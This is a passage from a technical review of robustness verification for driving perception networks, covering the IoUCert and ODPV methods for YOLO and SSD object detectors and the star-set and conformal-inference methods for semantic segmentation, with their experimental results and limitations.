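Because the detector reports only its highest-scoring box, the method must also account for every box that could score highest. If one box's score ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's from 0.7 to 0.8, either could be reported. IoUCert therefore keeps every box whose upper score bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any box. It classifies the image as robust if all these candidates have the right class, a sufficient score and a sufficient IoU, and as non-robust if the bounds show that every candidate must fail. Otherwise, Venus splits the problem and repeats the calculation on each part. When there are too many candidates, IoUCert can skip the IoU step and split immediately.

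YOLOv3 also requires bounds for the LeakyReLU activation, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor α instead of setting them to zero. For an unstable neuron, the lower bound can be a line with any slope from α to 1. Earlier work always used α. IoUCert uses α if the input range extends further below zero than above, and 1 otherwise, which minimises the area between the upper and lower bounds. With α = 0.1 and an input between −2 and 5, using a slope of 1 instead of α reduces the area from 15.75 to 6.3.

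### What IoUCert proved

For each network, the main experiments used 50 runway images that it handled correctly without perturbation. The SSD has 11.3 million parameters and YOLOv3-tiny, a small YOLO network, has 8.7 million. Both take 128 × 128 pixel images. Each cell in the table gives the number of images proven robust, followed by the mean time per image, including images with counterexamples.

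| Network and perturbation | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, brightness | 48 (29 s) | 40 (731 s) | 9 (458 s) | 0 (222 s) |
| SSD, contrast | 49 (24 s) | 42 (359 s) | 30 (886 s) | 14 (743 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny, brightness | 50 (10 s) | 50 (191 s) | 42 (381 s) | 40 (593 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny, contrast | 50 (10 s) | 50 (168 s) | 43 (350 s) | 40 (429 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny, horizontal motion blur | 50 (7 s) | 50 (11 s) | 50 (75 s) | 50 (153 s) |

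In these runs, IoUCert timed out on only three images, all for the SSD at a brightness limit of 0.5. For every other image that it could not prove robust, it showed that the property fails. This is a big advance on VerifIoU, whose proofs for a much simpler network already succeeded less often at a brightness limit of 0.008.

A smaller network, the scaled-down YOLOv2 from the annual verification competition, was far quicker to verify. On photographs of everyday objects, IoUCert verified 47 of 50 images at a brightness limit of 0.1, in 24 seconds on average. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the network's designers also trained it on adversarial examples with a penalty on large weights, which makes proofs easier.

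IoUCert's success on SSD and YOLOv3 also depends on changes to the problem, beginning with the networks themselves. The original designs shrink their feature maps with max pooling, which a verifier has to approximate or split. Brückner and colleagues substituted average pooling, a linear operation that bound propagation handles exactly. They measured the effect by training YOLOv3-tiny both ways on 64 × 64 images. The two versions detected runways about equally well, with a mean average precision of 86.6% for average pooling and 86.9% for max pooling at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Verification was a different matter:

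| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 × 64 pixels | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ε = 0.01 | 50 proven (3 s) | 50 proven (113 s) |
| Brightness, ε = 0.1 | 50 proven (20 s) | 41 proven, 9 timeouts (970 s) |
| Brightness, ε = 0.3 | 50 proven (56 s) | 15 proven, 33 timeouts (1,602 s) |
| Contrast, ε = 0.3 | 50 proven (39 s) | 6 proven, 44 timeouts (1,751 s) |

Most of the proofs for the max-pooling version cover only small perturbations and small images. This gives manufacturers a reason to design detectors with average pooling from the start, provided they remain accurate on road scenes, which the study did not test.

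The restriction to one object also weakens the guarantee. The paper says that reducing NMS to the choice of the top box loses no generality, but its appendix notes that NMS may let a second, false box through, in which case keeping only the top box turns a wrong result into a correct one. An image that IoUCert proves robust could therefore still produce a false box elsewhere when the detector runs with ordinary NMS. The confidence threshold for counting a box as a detection was also low, at 0.15.

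The guarantee is most limited in the perturbations it covers. Brightness and contrast each have an effective input dimension of 1, as does motion blur once its angle and kernel size are fixed, so Venus can split the input range. If every value of a 128 × 128 colour image could change independently, the dimension would be 49,152, far too high for such splitting. The paper mentions white noise as a standard perturbation but reports no white-noise experiments in its main results or appendices. For box positions under independent pixel changes, the sound proofs in this line of work still cover only the simple networks studied by Cohen's and Elboher's teams.

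Newer YOLO versions add attention layers or drop anchors, and Brückner's team lists both changes as unsolved problems for current verifiers. *LipSSD* (2026), published four months later, says that formal verification of detectors is still limited in scope and cannot yet be applied to large models and datasets. Sampling methods can handle full-size YOLO detectors, but they give only statistical guarantees.

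### Why tighter bounds saved little time

Brückner and colleagues also ran their framework with VerifIoU's bounds in place of their own, which shows how much their exact treatment of offsets contributed. On the SSD with a brightness limit of 0.02, the exact treatment made the IoU ranges less than half as wide on average. The paper reports that the tighter ranges avoided over 95% of branches where VerifIoU's ranges were wider than 0.5.

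The complete verification runs barely changed. At the same brightness limit, the number of branches for all 50 images fell from 378 to 370, and the mean time fell from 114.5 to 114.1 seconds. The 95% figure was measured on every box the network outputs, and most of those probably had no chance of being the top one.

The appendix gives a simple formula for the balance. If the older method explores n branches and the tighter bounds avoid s of them, then

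time saved = s × (cost of one branch with tighter bounds) − n × (extra cost of the tighter bounds per branch).

With n = 378 and s = 8, the tighter bounds save time only if they add less than about 2% to the time each branch takes. They just about met that threshold on the SSD. On the smaller YOLOv2, where a branch takes much less time, they avoided 6 of 1,102 branches at a brightness limit of 0.3 but made verification 3.3% slower.

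Most of the computation is in the network itself. The SSD figures amount to roughly 15 seconds per branch, and bounding the convolutional layers probably takes nearly all of that time. When those bounds are too loose, Venus has to split, and a better IoU formula at the end cannot tighten them. VerifIoU never splits, which is why exact IoU bounds made such a difference there. So IoUCert's larger proven limits probably come more from branching over one-parameter perturbations and from average pooling than from its 169 points.

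### Two-stage detectors

SSD and YOLO predict boxes from an image in one pass, while Faster R-CNN, another widely used detector, uses two stages. As *Few-Shot Learning in Video and 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes it, a region proposal network first predicts whether each anchor box contains an object and how to adjust the box. The detector selects the most promising adjusted boxes as proposals. A second network then assigns a class to each proposal and refines its position.

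Proposals vary in size, but the second network needs a fixed-size input. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a region pooling layer produces this input by dividing up the part of the backbone's feature map under each proposal. The standard version outputs the largest feature value in each cell of a fixed grid.

Faster R-CNN makes a discrete decision in the middle of its computation when it selects proposals. YOLO makes the corresponding decision last, so IoUCert can check every candidate for the top box. For Faster R-CNN, a verifier would have to pass every proposal that might survive the selection through the second network, and the detector normally selects several hundred even without a perturbation.

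Region pooling is harder to handle because it reads positions that the first stage has just calculated, whereas a convolution reads the same positions in every image. It also rounds those positions to whole cells of the feature map. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) notes that this rounding misaligns the features and makes boxes less accurate. A verifier must also account for the jumps in output that rounding can cause. If each cell covers 16 pixels, an edge at pixel 119 (7.44 cells) rounds to 7 and an edge at pixel 121 (7.56 cells) rounds to 8, so a two-pixel shift gives the second network a different column of features.

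If each of a proposal's four edges could round to either of two values, the verifier would have to handle 16 possible rectangles, or 4,800 for 300 proposals. Bounding each one separately is slow, while covering them all with one larger set gives loose bounds. Later detectors interpolate between neighbouring cells instead of rounding. This removes the jumps that rounding causes, but interpolation multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain features, and the verifier has to approximate those products too.

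A similar problem arises when two networks work in sequence. In the landing system that Cohen and colleagues have in mind, the runway box determines how the image is cropped, and a second network finds the runway's corners in the crop. They combined their results with published proofs for a corner network by taking the smaller of the two tolerances. Under white noise, all boxes were stable up to 0.0002, but all corner predictions only up to 0.00000001, so the combined tolerance was 0.00000001. They call this combination naive, and even that figure is optimistic because the corner proofs cover only noise on a fixed crop, while noise that moves the box also moves the crop.

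No published sound proof appears to cover Faster R-CNN or any other two-stage detector. Randomized smoothing works on Faster R-CNN because it needs only the detector's outputs, but the guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector.

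## Sampling guarantees for full-size YOLO detectors

Liu and colleagues use sampling to analyse much larger detectors than the sound proofs can handle. Their method, Object Detection Probabilistic Verification (ODPV), works on unmodified YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 networks with 640 × 640 colour images, and it includes the NMS step. ODPV needs only the network's outputs, so it can handle max pooling and attention layers. However, it guarantees only that most random perturbations leave an object detected.

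### Estimating the outputs from samples

According to the ODPV paper, a YOLO network of this kind produces 25,200 candidate boxes. With 80 object classes, each box has 85 numbers, for a total of about 2.1 million outputs. ODPV estimates a range for each output, and these ranges together form an output region.

The method first runs the network on 30,000 random noisy copies of the image and sets a range for each output from the furthest it moves from its original value. It then runs the network on 5,000 new copies and finds the smallest single factor that widens all the ranges enough to contain the new outputs. If one output moved by at most 2 pixels in the first batch and 2.5 in the second, and no other output exceeded its range by a larger proportion, every range grows by 25%.

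Using a single factor keeps the number of samples low. A standard result on sampled optimisation requires

N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2d + 2d ln(2/α)/α,

where d is the number of quantities fitted to the samples, α is the share of perturbations that may fall outside the region, and β is the chance that the whole statement is wrong. Fitting a separate limit for every output would take about a billion samples. ODPV has already fixed the region's shape when it draws the second batch, so d = 1. With α = β = 0.0099, the three terms are 932.4, 2 and 1,072.4, and the bound is 2,007 samples. The authors use 5,000. The size of the first batch does not affect the guarantee, but a larger batch usually gives a tighter region.

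### Checking NMS over the whole region

ODPV next searches for one candidate box that detects the object with a confidence of at least 0.25 throughout the region and that no badly placed box can delete.

Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches the region for the lowest possible IoU. ODPV uses yes-or-no variables to encode the maxima and minima in the overlap formula, which makes this a mixed-integer problem. Like Elboher's team, ODPV avoids the division by testing one threshold at a time. It halves the range of possible thresholds about 17 times to locate the bound to within 0.00001. The NMS check takes 4.9 seconds per object on average, because ODPV first discards the candidates that cannot affect the result.

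This step uses no sampling and is sound for the given region, but it is incomplete because it can reject an object that different boxes detect under different perturbations. ODPV labels such an object "unsafe", so the label does not prove a failure exists.

### Refining the region around a counterexample

The region contains many outputs that the network never produces, because it lets all 2.1 million values vary independently. When the NMS check finds a violating output, ODPV estimates how close the network can come to it and removes a ball around that output from the region.

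The estimate uses 2,000 new noisy copies. Let B be the distance from the violating output to the nearest sampled output, and A the distance to the farthest. A ball of radius B would be too large, since the samples are unlikely to include the closest output the network can reach. ODPV therefore uses

radius = (B − C(A − B)) / (1 + 2C),

or zero if this is negative. The constant C measures how tightly the outputs cluster. ODPV takes 3,000 sampled outputs, compares each with ten others, and divides the smallest distance by the difference between the largest and the smallest. C is the highest of these 3,000 ratios. With B = 10, A = 12 and C = 2, the radius is only 1.2.

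The solver then repeats the NMS check without the ball. Refinement raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the network and the noise level. It stops after one round because each further round would lower both the guaranteed share and the confidence by about one percentage point.

### Where the 98% comes from

The output region misses at most 0.99% of perturbations, and the ball that ODPV removes contains at most another 0.99%. If the NMS check succeeds, at most 1.98% of perturbations can make the object disappear. The chances of a wrong estimate also add up to just under 2%, so the 2% limit on these perturbations holds with 98% confidence. The total is 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 samples, because the refinement step reuses earlier samples to calculate C.

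A much simpler test gives the same guarantee. It fixes the object and the IoU threshold, runs the complete detector on 194 random noisy copies of the image, and checks that the detector finds the object every time. If the detector missed the object in more than 2% of noisy copies, the chance of 194 successes in a row would be below 0.98¹⁹⁴, which is less than 2%. The ODPV paper compares its method with an older sampling method that would need 11.6 million samples, but that figure assumes a separate IoU bound for each of the 25,200 candidate boxes, which the no-disappearance property does not require.

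ODPV's extra samples are useful because they give a region that covers all outputs at once. Before refinement, the same region can be used for several objects, thresholds and properties. The region also adds a safety margin, since an object passes only if the whole region does.

Even so, the guarantee is modest for driving. At 30 frames per second with fresh noise in each frame, a 2% failure rate would mean a missed detection every 1.7 seconds on average. The confidence level also applies to each object separately, so about ten of 500 certificates could be wrong.

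### Results on COCO and on vehicle images

The main experiments used 100 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 527 labelled objects. Uniform noise changed each colour value by at most one or two grey levels (1/255 or 2/255). The experiments excluded larger limits because they made the networks so fragile that a few samples revealed failures. To judge the certificates, each object was tested on a million further random perturbations. The table shows four of the eight networks at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

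| Network and noise limit | Robust objects (of 527) | Robust objects certified | Non-robust objects certified | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, 1/255 | 374 | 95.7% | 1.3% | 108.5 |
| YOLOv3, 2/255 | 365 | 85.8% | 0% | 105.0 |
| YOLOv5 medium, 1/255 | 354 | 96.0% | 2.9% | 43.6 |
| YOLOv5 medium, 2/255 | 344 | 92.4% | 0.5% | 42.8 |
| YOLOv8 medium, 1/255 | 376 | 97.3% | 2.6% | 50.7 |
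| YOLOv8 medium, 2/255 | 361 | 93.9% | 2.4% | 49.6 |
| YOLO11 extra-large, 1/255 | 390 | 94.9% | 2.9% | 147.2 |
| YOLO11 extra-large, 2/255 | 379 | 85.2% | 1.4% | 141.9 |

The paper's table gives no unit for the run times, but a related graph uses seconds. The older sampling method took about four to ten times as long with a million samples and supported only an 86% guarantee.

For the largest YOLO11 network at one grey level, the percentages mean that ODPV certified 370 of the 390 robust objects and 4 of the 137 others. These four are consistent with the guarantee, because an object apparently counts as non-robust after one failure in a million draws, whereas the certificate allows 20,000. For the 370, the million successful draws are stronger evidence than the certificate, because they put the failure rate below about 4 in a million with 98% confidence.

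Doubling the noise raised the number of non-robust objects only from 137 to 148, so the detector probably missed or badly located most of them in the original photograph.

Liu's team also tested 40 images from their own automated vehicles, and every object that ODPV certified in them was robust. But the noise limits were only a third and two thirds of a grey level. At the smaller limit, rounding each pixel to a whole grey level, as is standard in ordinary camera images, would restore the original image exactly.

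### Why random noise rarely resembles an attack

The paper also reports results for projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce the overlap as much as possible within the noise limit. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the certified IoU and the IoU after the attack differed by 0.42 to 0.53 on average. The paper treats a smaller difference as a sign of a tighter bound, which would be right for a deterministic lower bound because no attack can push the overlap below it. However, another figure in the paper labels the difference as certified IoU minus attacked IoU and shows positive values, which suggests that attacks often pushed the overlap below the certified bound. If so, an object certified at an IoU of 0.8 could fall to 0.3 and count as lost.

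The guarantee allows this because attacks make up a tiny share of the noise distribution. Suppose a detection score depends linearly on the image's n = 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 colour values, all with weights of the same size w. An attacker with limit ε can push every value in the harmful direction and lower the score by nεw. Under uniform noise with the same limit, most of the changes cancel out, and the score's standard deviation is only εw√(n/3). The attack's effect is √(3n) = 1,920 times that. For noise to lower the score by even 1% as much as the attack, it would have to land 19 standard deviations from the mean, which has a probability below 1 in 10⁸⁰.

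A similar ratio appears in real image classifiers, which are not linear. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that linear classifiers tolerate larger random noise than adversarial perturbations, by a factor proportional to √n. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended this result to networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image, and confirmed it on a large photograph classifier. For a 640 × 640 colour image, √n is about 1,100. If detectors behave similarly, surviving random noise of one grey level implies resistance to attacks of only about a thousandth of a grey level.

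A detector that used up its full 2% allowance would have failures very close to many of the images on which it succeeds. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies a geometric theorem that holds for any model under Gaussian noise. If a model fails on 2% of noisy copies, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 2.05 standard deviations of a failing image in L2 distance. A typical noisy copy is about 1,100 standard deviations from the original, or 540 times as far.

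More samples cannot realistically close this gap. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) show that an estimate of a dynamical system's reachable set can cover almost all the probability while missing a thin, distant part of the set. They prove that the number of independent samples needed to locate the whole set to a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension in the worst case.

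### Are the certificates unsound?

Brückner and colleagues write that ODPV "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". This is true of the sampling method by the usual definition of soundness, because ODPV can certify an object even when some perturbation within the limit makes it disappear, as in the four YOLO11 cases. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, likewise say that sampling-based approaches provide no formal guarantees. They propose running a local robustness check at each sampled input, but no sound check of this kind exists for full-size YOLO.

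The ODPV paper says that it cannot give deterministic guarantees. Its statistical claim can be true even when some inputs fail, so finding such inputs does not refute it. The criticism about small models also does not account for an appendix where the paper applies a deterministic refinement step to a six-layer runway detector from Cohen's study and describes the result as sound verification.

Liu's team call deterministic proof infeasible for full-size YOLO, and Aubard and colleagues say the same of most detectors of realistic size, given limited resources. ODPV cites NP-completeness, which sets no size limit by itself. Its estimate that basic bound propagation would need over 5,000 GB of memory is a better argument for infeasibility. ODPV also states that existing tools handle only two or three convolutional layers. That is no longer true because of IoUCert, but IoUCert's largest images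 have a twenty-fifth as many pixels as ODPV's.

They also argue that a guarantee for nearly all perturbations is enough for sensor noise, and that demanding robustness to every perturbation often makes a network much less accurate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar case. This is reasonable if the assumed noise matches the camera's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, call the usual uniform and Gaussian noise distributions "merely illustrative" and note that real noise can be stronger in dark areas and motion blur can depend on an object's speed. They instead search a set of possible distributions for the one that causes the most failures. If the set includes every distribution within the perturbation limit, the result is the same as worst-case robustness.

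ODPV's theorem holds for any distribution that allows independent draws, so a manufacturer could replace uniform noise with a measured noise model. The certificate would still not protect against an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

IoUCert's published results do not fill that gap for independent pixel changes, because its perturbations have only one free parameter. Sampling comes much closer to a proof in that setting. For example, if brightness varies uniformly, a 2% guarantee allows failures on at most 2% of the brightness range.

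## Reachable sets for semantic segmentation networks

A segmentation network has no NMS step, so each pixel's label can be verified from the ranges of its output scores alone. If the lowest score that "road" can reach at a pixel is higher than the highest score of any other class, every image in the perturbation set gets the label "road" there. Computing these ranges is difficult because there are so many scores, 8.3 million for a 720 × 960 street image with 12 classes. Researchers working on NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, first computed sound reachable sets layer by layer, which worked for small images of digits. They later estimated the sets from random samples, which works for street scenes but gives only a statistical guarantee.

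### Images as weighted sums

The sound method builds on star sets, which consist of a centre vector plus weighted direction vectors. The image sets of Tran and colleagues, called ImageStars, use images in place of vectors. An ImageStar contains all images of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d.

Here c is the anchor image, v₁ to vₘ are the generator images, and the matrix C and the vector d limit the weights. For a grey image in which one pixel may change by up to 2, the anchor is the original image, the only generator is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and its weight α lies between −2 and 2.

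Because convolution is linear apart from the constant it adds, NNV only has to convolve the anchor and each generator, then add the constant to the anchor. The limits do not change. Suppose a 2 × 2 patch has the values 2 and 4 + α in its top row and 0 and 3 in its bottom row. A filter that adds the top two values, subtracts the bottom left one and then subtracts 1 gives 5 + α. Average pooling gives 2.25 + α/4. Both results are exact for every permitted α.

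Many segmentation networks also contain dilated or transposed convolutions. Dilated convolution spreads the filter's entries apart, so the filter covers a wider area with the same number of weights. Transposed convolution enlarges a feature map by multiplying the filter by each input value, placing the results in a larger grid and adding them where they overlap. Both operations are linear, so the same procedure handles them exactly.

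Max pooling on the same patch returns 4 + α if α ≥ −1, and 3 otherwise, so exact analysis splits the set in two at α = −1. To avoid the split, NNV can introduce a new variable β for the maximum, where β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6. The resulting set is sound but larger than the exact one. At α = −2, the true maximum is 3, but β can be anything from 3 to 6.

At every unstable ReLU neuron, NNV must also either split the set or approximate the output. To avoid splitting, it adds a variable y for the neuron's output and keeps the usual linear upper bound and two lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, where z is the neuron's input. For a single neuron, this is tighter than ordinary linear bound propagation, which keeps only one lower bound. However, the number of variables grows with every ReLU layer, and finding precise ranges for the neurons' inputs takes a lot of computation.

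Finding each precise range requires solving two linear programs, one to minimise z and one to maximise it, subject to all the limits collected so far. Tran and colleagues estimate that finding the ranges for a 224 × 224 feature map with 32 channels would take about 10 hours at 0.01 seconds per program. At the same speed, a single layer with a 64-channel map at half the height and width of a 1024 × 2048 image would take nearly eight days.

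### Relaxed reachability

In *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) reported the first sound verification of segmentation networks. They saved time by solving only some of the linear programs that refine the neurons' ranges. NNV can quickly estimate each range from the ranges of the weights alone. This estimate always contains the true range but is often too wide. The user chooses a relaxation factor to control how much NNV refines the estimates. At 0, it refines every range that the estimate leaves unstable, at 0.5 it solves half of the programs, and at 1 it solves none. The result is sound at any setting.

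Skipping a linear program reduces precision. If the quick range is [−3, 5] and the linear programs would narrow it to [−1, 4], the area between the upper and lower limits would shrink from 7.5 to 2. Narrowing [−0.2, 3] to [0.1, 2.8] would show that the neuron is always active and needs no approximation. Relaxation saves the most time in networks where the ReLU layers take up most of the analysis.

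The study also found that networks with average pooling, transposed convolution and few ReLU layers were both accurate and easier to verify. Brückner's team later found the same advantage of average pooling in YOLOv3-tiny.

The networks in the 2021 study label handwritten digits. In 2023, Pal, Lee and Johnson reused five of them in *Benchmark* and trained three more. Some of the networks take 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of a single digit, and the others take 64 × 84 pixel images of up to three digits. Their mean IoU on unperturbed images ranges from 0.62 to 0.87.

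Pal's team reported verification results for three of the 28 × 28 networks on 100 images. The perturbation darkened at most one to five bright pixels by up to one grey level. NNV proved an average of at least 99.98% of the output pixels robust, leaving at most about 12 of the 78,400 pixels across the 100 images undecided. The paper gives no run times.

The paper's 4 × 4 example compares the share of robust pixels with the robust IoU, which averages the overlap over all labels that occur. Three pixels belong to the digit 1 and thirteen to the background. If an attack makes the network label two background pixels as a 7, the share of robust pixels falls only to 87.5%, but the robust IoU falls from 1 to 0.62. The background's overlap drops to 11/13, and the 7 scores 0 because there is no 7 in the image.

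These perturbation sets change far fewer pixels than can vary in a street scene. A 1024 × 2048 image has about 2,700 times as many pixels as a 28 × 28 one, and sensor noise can change nearly all of them at once. If a camera stores whole grey levels and five pixels may each darken by one level, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible images, so running the network on each would check them all without a verifier. The proof also covers the fractional values in between, which such a camera never produces.

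NNV's *Semantic Segmentation* tutorial poses a harder problem in which every pixel of a 64 × 84 image may change by up to 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. Testing every possible image is infeasible, because changing each pixel by at most one whole level gives about 3⁵³⁷⁶ images. The tutorial uses a relaxation factor of 0.5 but lists no result for this problem. It says that even relaxed reachability may be intractable for full-size street-scene networks and recommends the sampling method instead.

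### Later deterministic results

NNV came fifth of thirteen tools in the 2026 competition reported by Ladner and colleagues, so its difficulty with large segmentation networks is not due to neglect of the tool. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that formal methods for segmentation still work only on toy datasets or give bounds too loose to use. They add that the segmentation networks in verification competitions have fewer than a million parameters.

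Others have verified larger networks, but only for uses other than driving. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante et al., 2023) analysed a network with millions of parameters that helps a landing aircraft estimate its position and orientation. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation* (Stuart, 2025) verified U-Nets, a common segmentation design, for medical images.

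Massena's team has a deterministic result on driving data, but only for segmentation networks trained under a constraint that fixes a Lipschitz constant L. They trained these networks on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes. An L2 change of size ε in the image can change the whole vector of output scores by at most Lε, so a ball of radius Lε around the original scores contains the reachable set, and no layer-by-layer analysis is necessary.

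The certificate relies on all pixels sharing this ball. For a pixel's label to change, its scores must move by at least the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. The squared movements add up across pixels, and their sum cannot exceed (Lε)². The method sorts the correctly labelled pixels by the squared movement each needs to change its label, then counts how many fit within this limit, starting with the smallest. With L = 1, ε = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2 at every pixel, each change uses at least 0.02 of the 0.25 limit, so at most 12 correct pixels can change, however large the image is. Checking each pixel separately would certify none of them, because any one could change on its own.

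Massena and colleagues compute such certificates in under 0.1 seconds for a 1024 × 1024 image. The bound is pessimistic because the ball may contain sets of scores that the network cannot produce. The larger restriction is that the method needs a network with a small known Lipschitz constant. For an ordinary segmentation network, any provable constant is usually far too large to be useful.

### Conformal inference from the start

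For ordinary networks on street scenes, Vanderbilt's researchers turned to conformal inference, which derives a guarantee from random samples whose distribution need not be known. Suppose an engineer draws 99 random perturbations and records one number for each, such as how far the output moved. The number from a 100th draw from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of not exceeding the 95th smallest of the first 99. In general, after m draws, the chance that the next number does not exceed the ℓ-th smallest is ℓ/(m + 1), or higher if there are ties. The argument requires only that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution.

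The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 draws the engineer might have had, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) therefore state separately the share of perturbations the threshold covers and their confidence in that share.

In most of their experiments, they draw 8,000 perturbations and use the second-highest number as the threshold. Let q be the value that exactly 0.1% of all perturbations exceed. The threshold falls below q only if at most one of the 8,000 draws exceeds q, which has a probability of

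0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.003.

With 99.7% confidence, the threshold therefore covers at least 99.9% of perturbations.

A segmentation network has millions of outputs, but the argument is based on a single number per draw. Like Liu's method for YOLO, the basic version of this method uses a separate sample to set a range for each output. For each new draw, it then records the single factor by which all the ranges must be scaled to contain the outputs. Allowing a 0.1% error for each of 8.3 million outputs separately would give no guarantee for the whole image, because the errors could add up to far more than 100%.

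### A surrogate whose outputs have known limits

The ranges from the basic version can be very wide when there are many outputs. In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues first addressed this by training a small ReLU network to imitate the segmentation network over the perturbation set. They computed a sound reachable set for the small network with NNV, then used conformal inference to determine how much to enlarge that set to cover the imitation's errors. These errors are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the final ranges are narrower. But the approach still relied on NNV's layer-by-layer analysis, which ran out of time or memory when many pixels could change.

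The later method builds its surrogate without training a network to imitate the original. It runs the segmentation network on 4,000 random perturbations and takes the convex hull of the outputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The surrogate is the original network plus a "clipping block", which moves each new output to the nearest point in the hull. The surrogate's outputs therefore lie in the hull for every perturbation, so the hull is a sound reachable set for the surrogate.

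To bound how far clipping moves the outputs, the method measures this distance on 8,000 fresh perturbations and uses conformal inference to set an error range for each score. The final range for a score runs from its lowest to its highest value in the hull, widened by the error range. To keep clipping manageable, the method first compresses the outputs to their main directions of variation. The error range also accounts for any error from this compression.

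A pixel counts as certified if the range for its original class lies wholly above the ranges for all other classes. The exact guarantee for one image is

Pr[ Pr[ every certified pixel keeps its label ] ≥ 0.999 ] ≥ 0.997.

The inner probability is over a new random perturbation, and the outer probability is over the 8,000 draws that set the error ranges. The inner guarantee covers all certified pixels at once, so it is stronger than a separate 99.9% guarantee for each pixel.

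One could obtain this guarantee without the hull by selecting the pixels whose labels never changed in the first 4,000 runs and then testing the whole selection on 8,000 new perturbations. The same probabilities would hold if no more than one of the new runs changed any selected label. However, a selection that failed this test would yield no certificate, whereas the surrogate always yields ranges and leaves more pixels undecided when those ranges are wide.

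### Results on X-rays and street scenes

Hashemi's team tested their methods on 200 images from each of four datasets.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Input size | Share of perturbations covered | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | U-Net | 14.8 million | 512 × 512, grey | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retina scans | U-Net | 5.5 million | 304 × 304, grey | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid street scenes | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 720 × 960, colour | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
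| Cityscapes street scenes | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 1024 × 2048, colour | 99% | 3.5 min |

Run time depends mainly on how many times the network runs, and perturbation size has little effect. Cityscapes took the least time because it used only 921 draws and the basic method without a surrogate. The surrogate had no clear benefit over the basic method on Cityscapes, which had the largest network. NNV and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on the two U-Nets and BiSeNet, on a machine with 512 GB of memory and a 48 GB GPU.

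On CamVid, one series of tests allowed all 2.07 million colour values to change within an L2 ball. Another darkened up to 41,472 bright pixels (6% of the image) almost to black, which gives an effective input dimension of 124,416. The quoted limit of five grey levels appears to be the range left to each value after darkening, not its distance from the original. The perturbation set therefore excludes the original image, which explains how the method can also find pixels whose label differs from the original under every perturbation in the set.

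Hashemi's team ran BiSeNet on a million further perturbations of one CamVid image to see how loose the certified ranges are. About three in a million produced outputs outside the ranges, whereas the guarantee allows a thousand in a million. The observed outputs spanned 53% of the certified width.

The Cityscapes results are the least informative, although they look the strongest. The network outputs 131,072 labels, one for every 16 pixels. At L2 radii from 0.17 to 0.82, the method left only 0.06% to 0.08% of them undecided, or about 100 labels, while two randomized smoothing methods left between 5% and 39% undecided. But the smoothing results cover every perturbation within the radius for a smoothed model, whereas those of Hashemi and colleagues cover 99% of uniform random draws for the original network.

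Uniform draws from an L2 ball spread the change over all 6.3 million colour values. Even at the largest radius, a typical value changes by less than a tenth of a grey level, so rounding to whole grey levels would undo nearly all the draws. An attacker with the same radius could change a single colour value by more than 200 grey levels. For future work, the paper suggests a version of conformal inference that allows for changes in the distribution.

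### Certainty, changed pixels and cost

| | Star sets, Pal and colleagues | Conformal inference, Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations covered | All in the set | At least 99.9% of random draws, with 99.7% confidence |
| Largest image with results at this level | 28 × 28, grey | 720 × 960, colour |
| Pixels that may change | Up to 5 | All 691,200 |
| Main cost | Linear programs and stored generator images | About 12,000 runs of the network |

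An ImageStar needs one generator for every input value that can change independently. For a full CamVid image, that means 2.07 million generators with 2.07 million values each, or about 17 terabytes at four bytes per value if stored in full. The first ReLU layer then adds more variables. Sampling, by contrast, needs the same 12,000 runs whether five pixels or all of them can change.

Certifying the 200 CamVid images for a single perturbation setting takes about 61 hours, at 18 minutes per image. This is practical for testing selected scenes before a release, but too slow to check frames while the vehicle drives. Among the methods here, only Massena's certificates are fast enough for that.

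## Randomized smoothing on detection and street-scene segmentation

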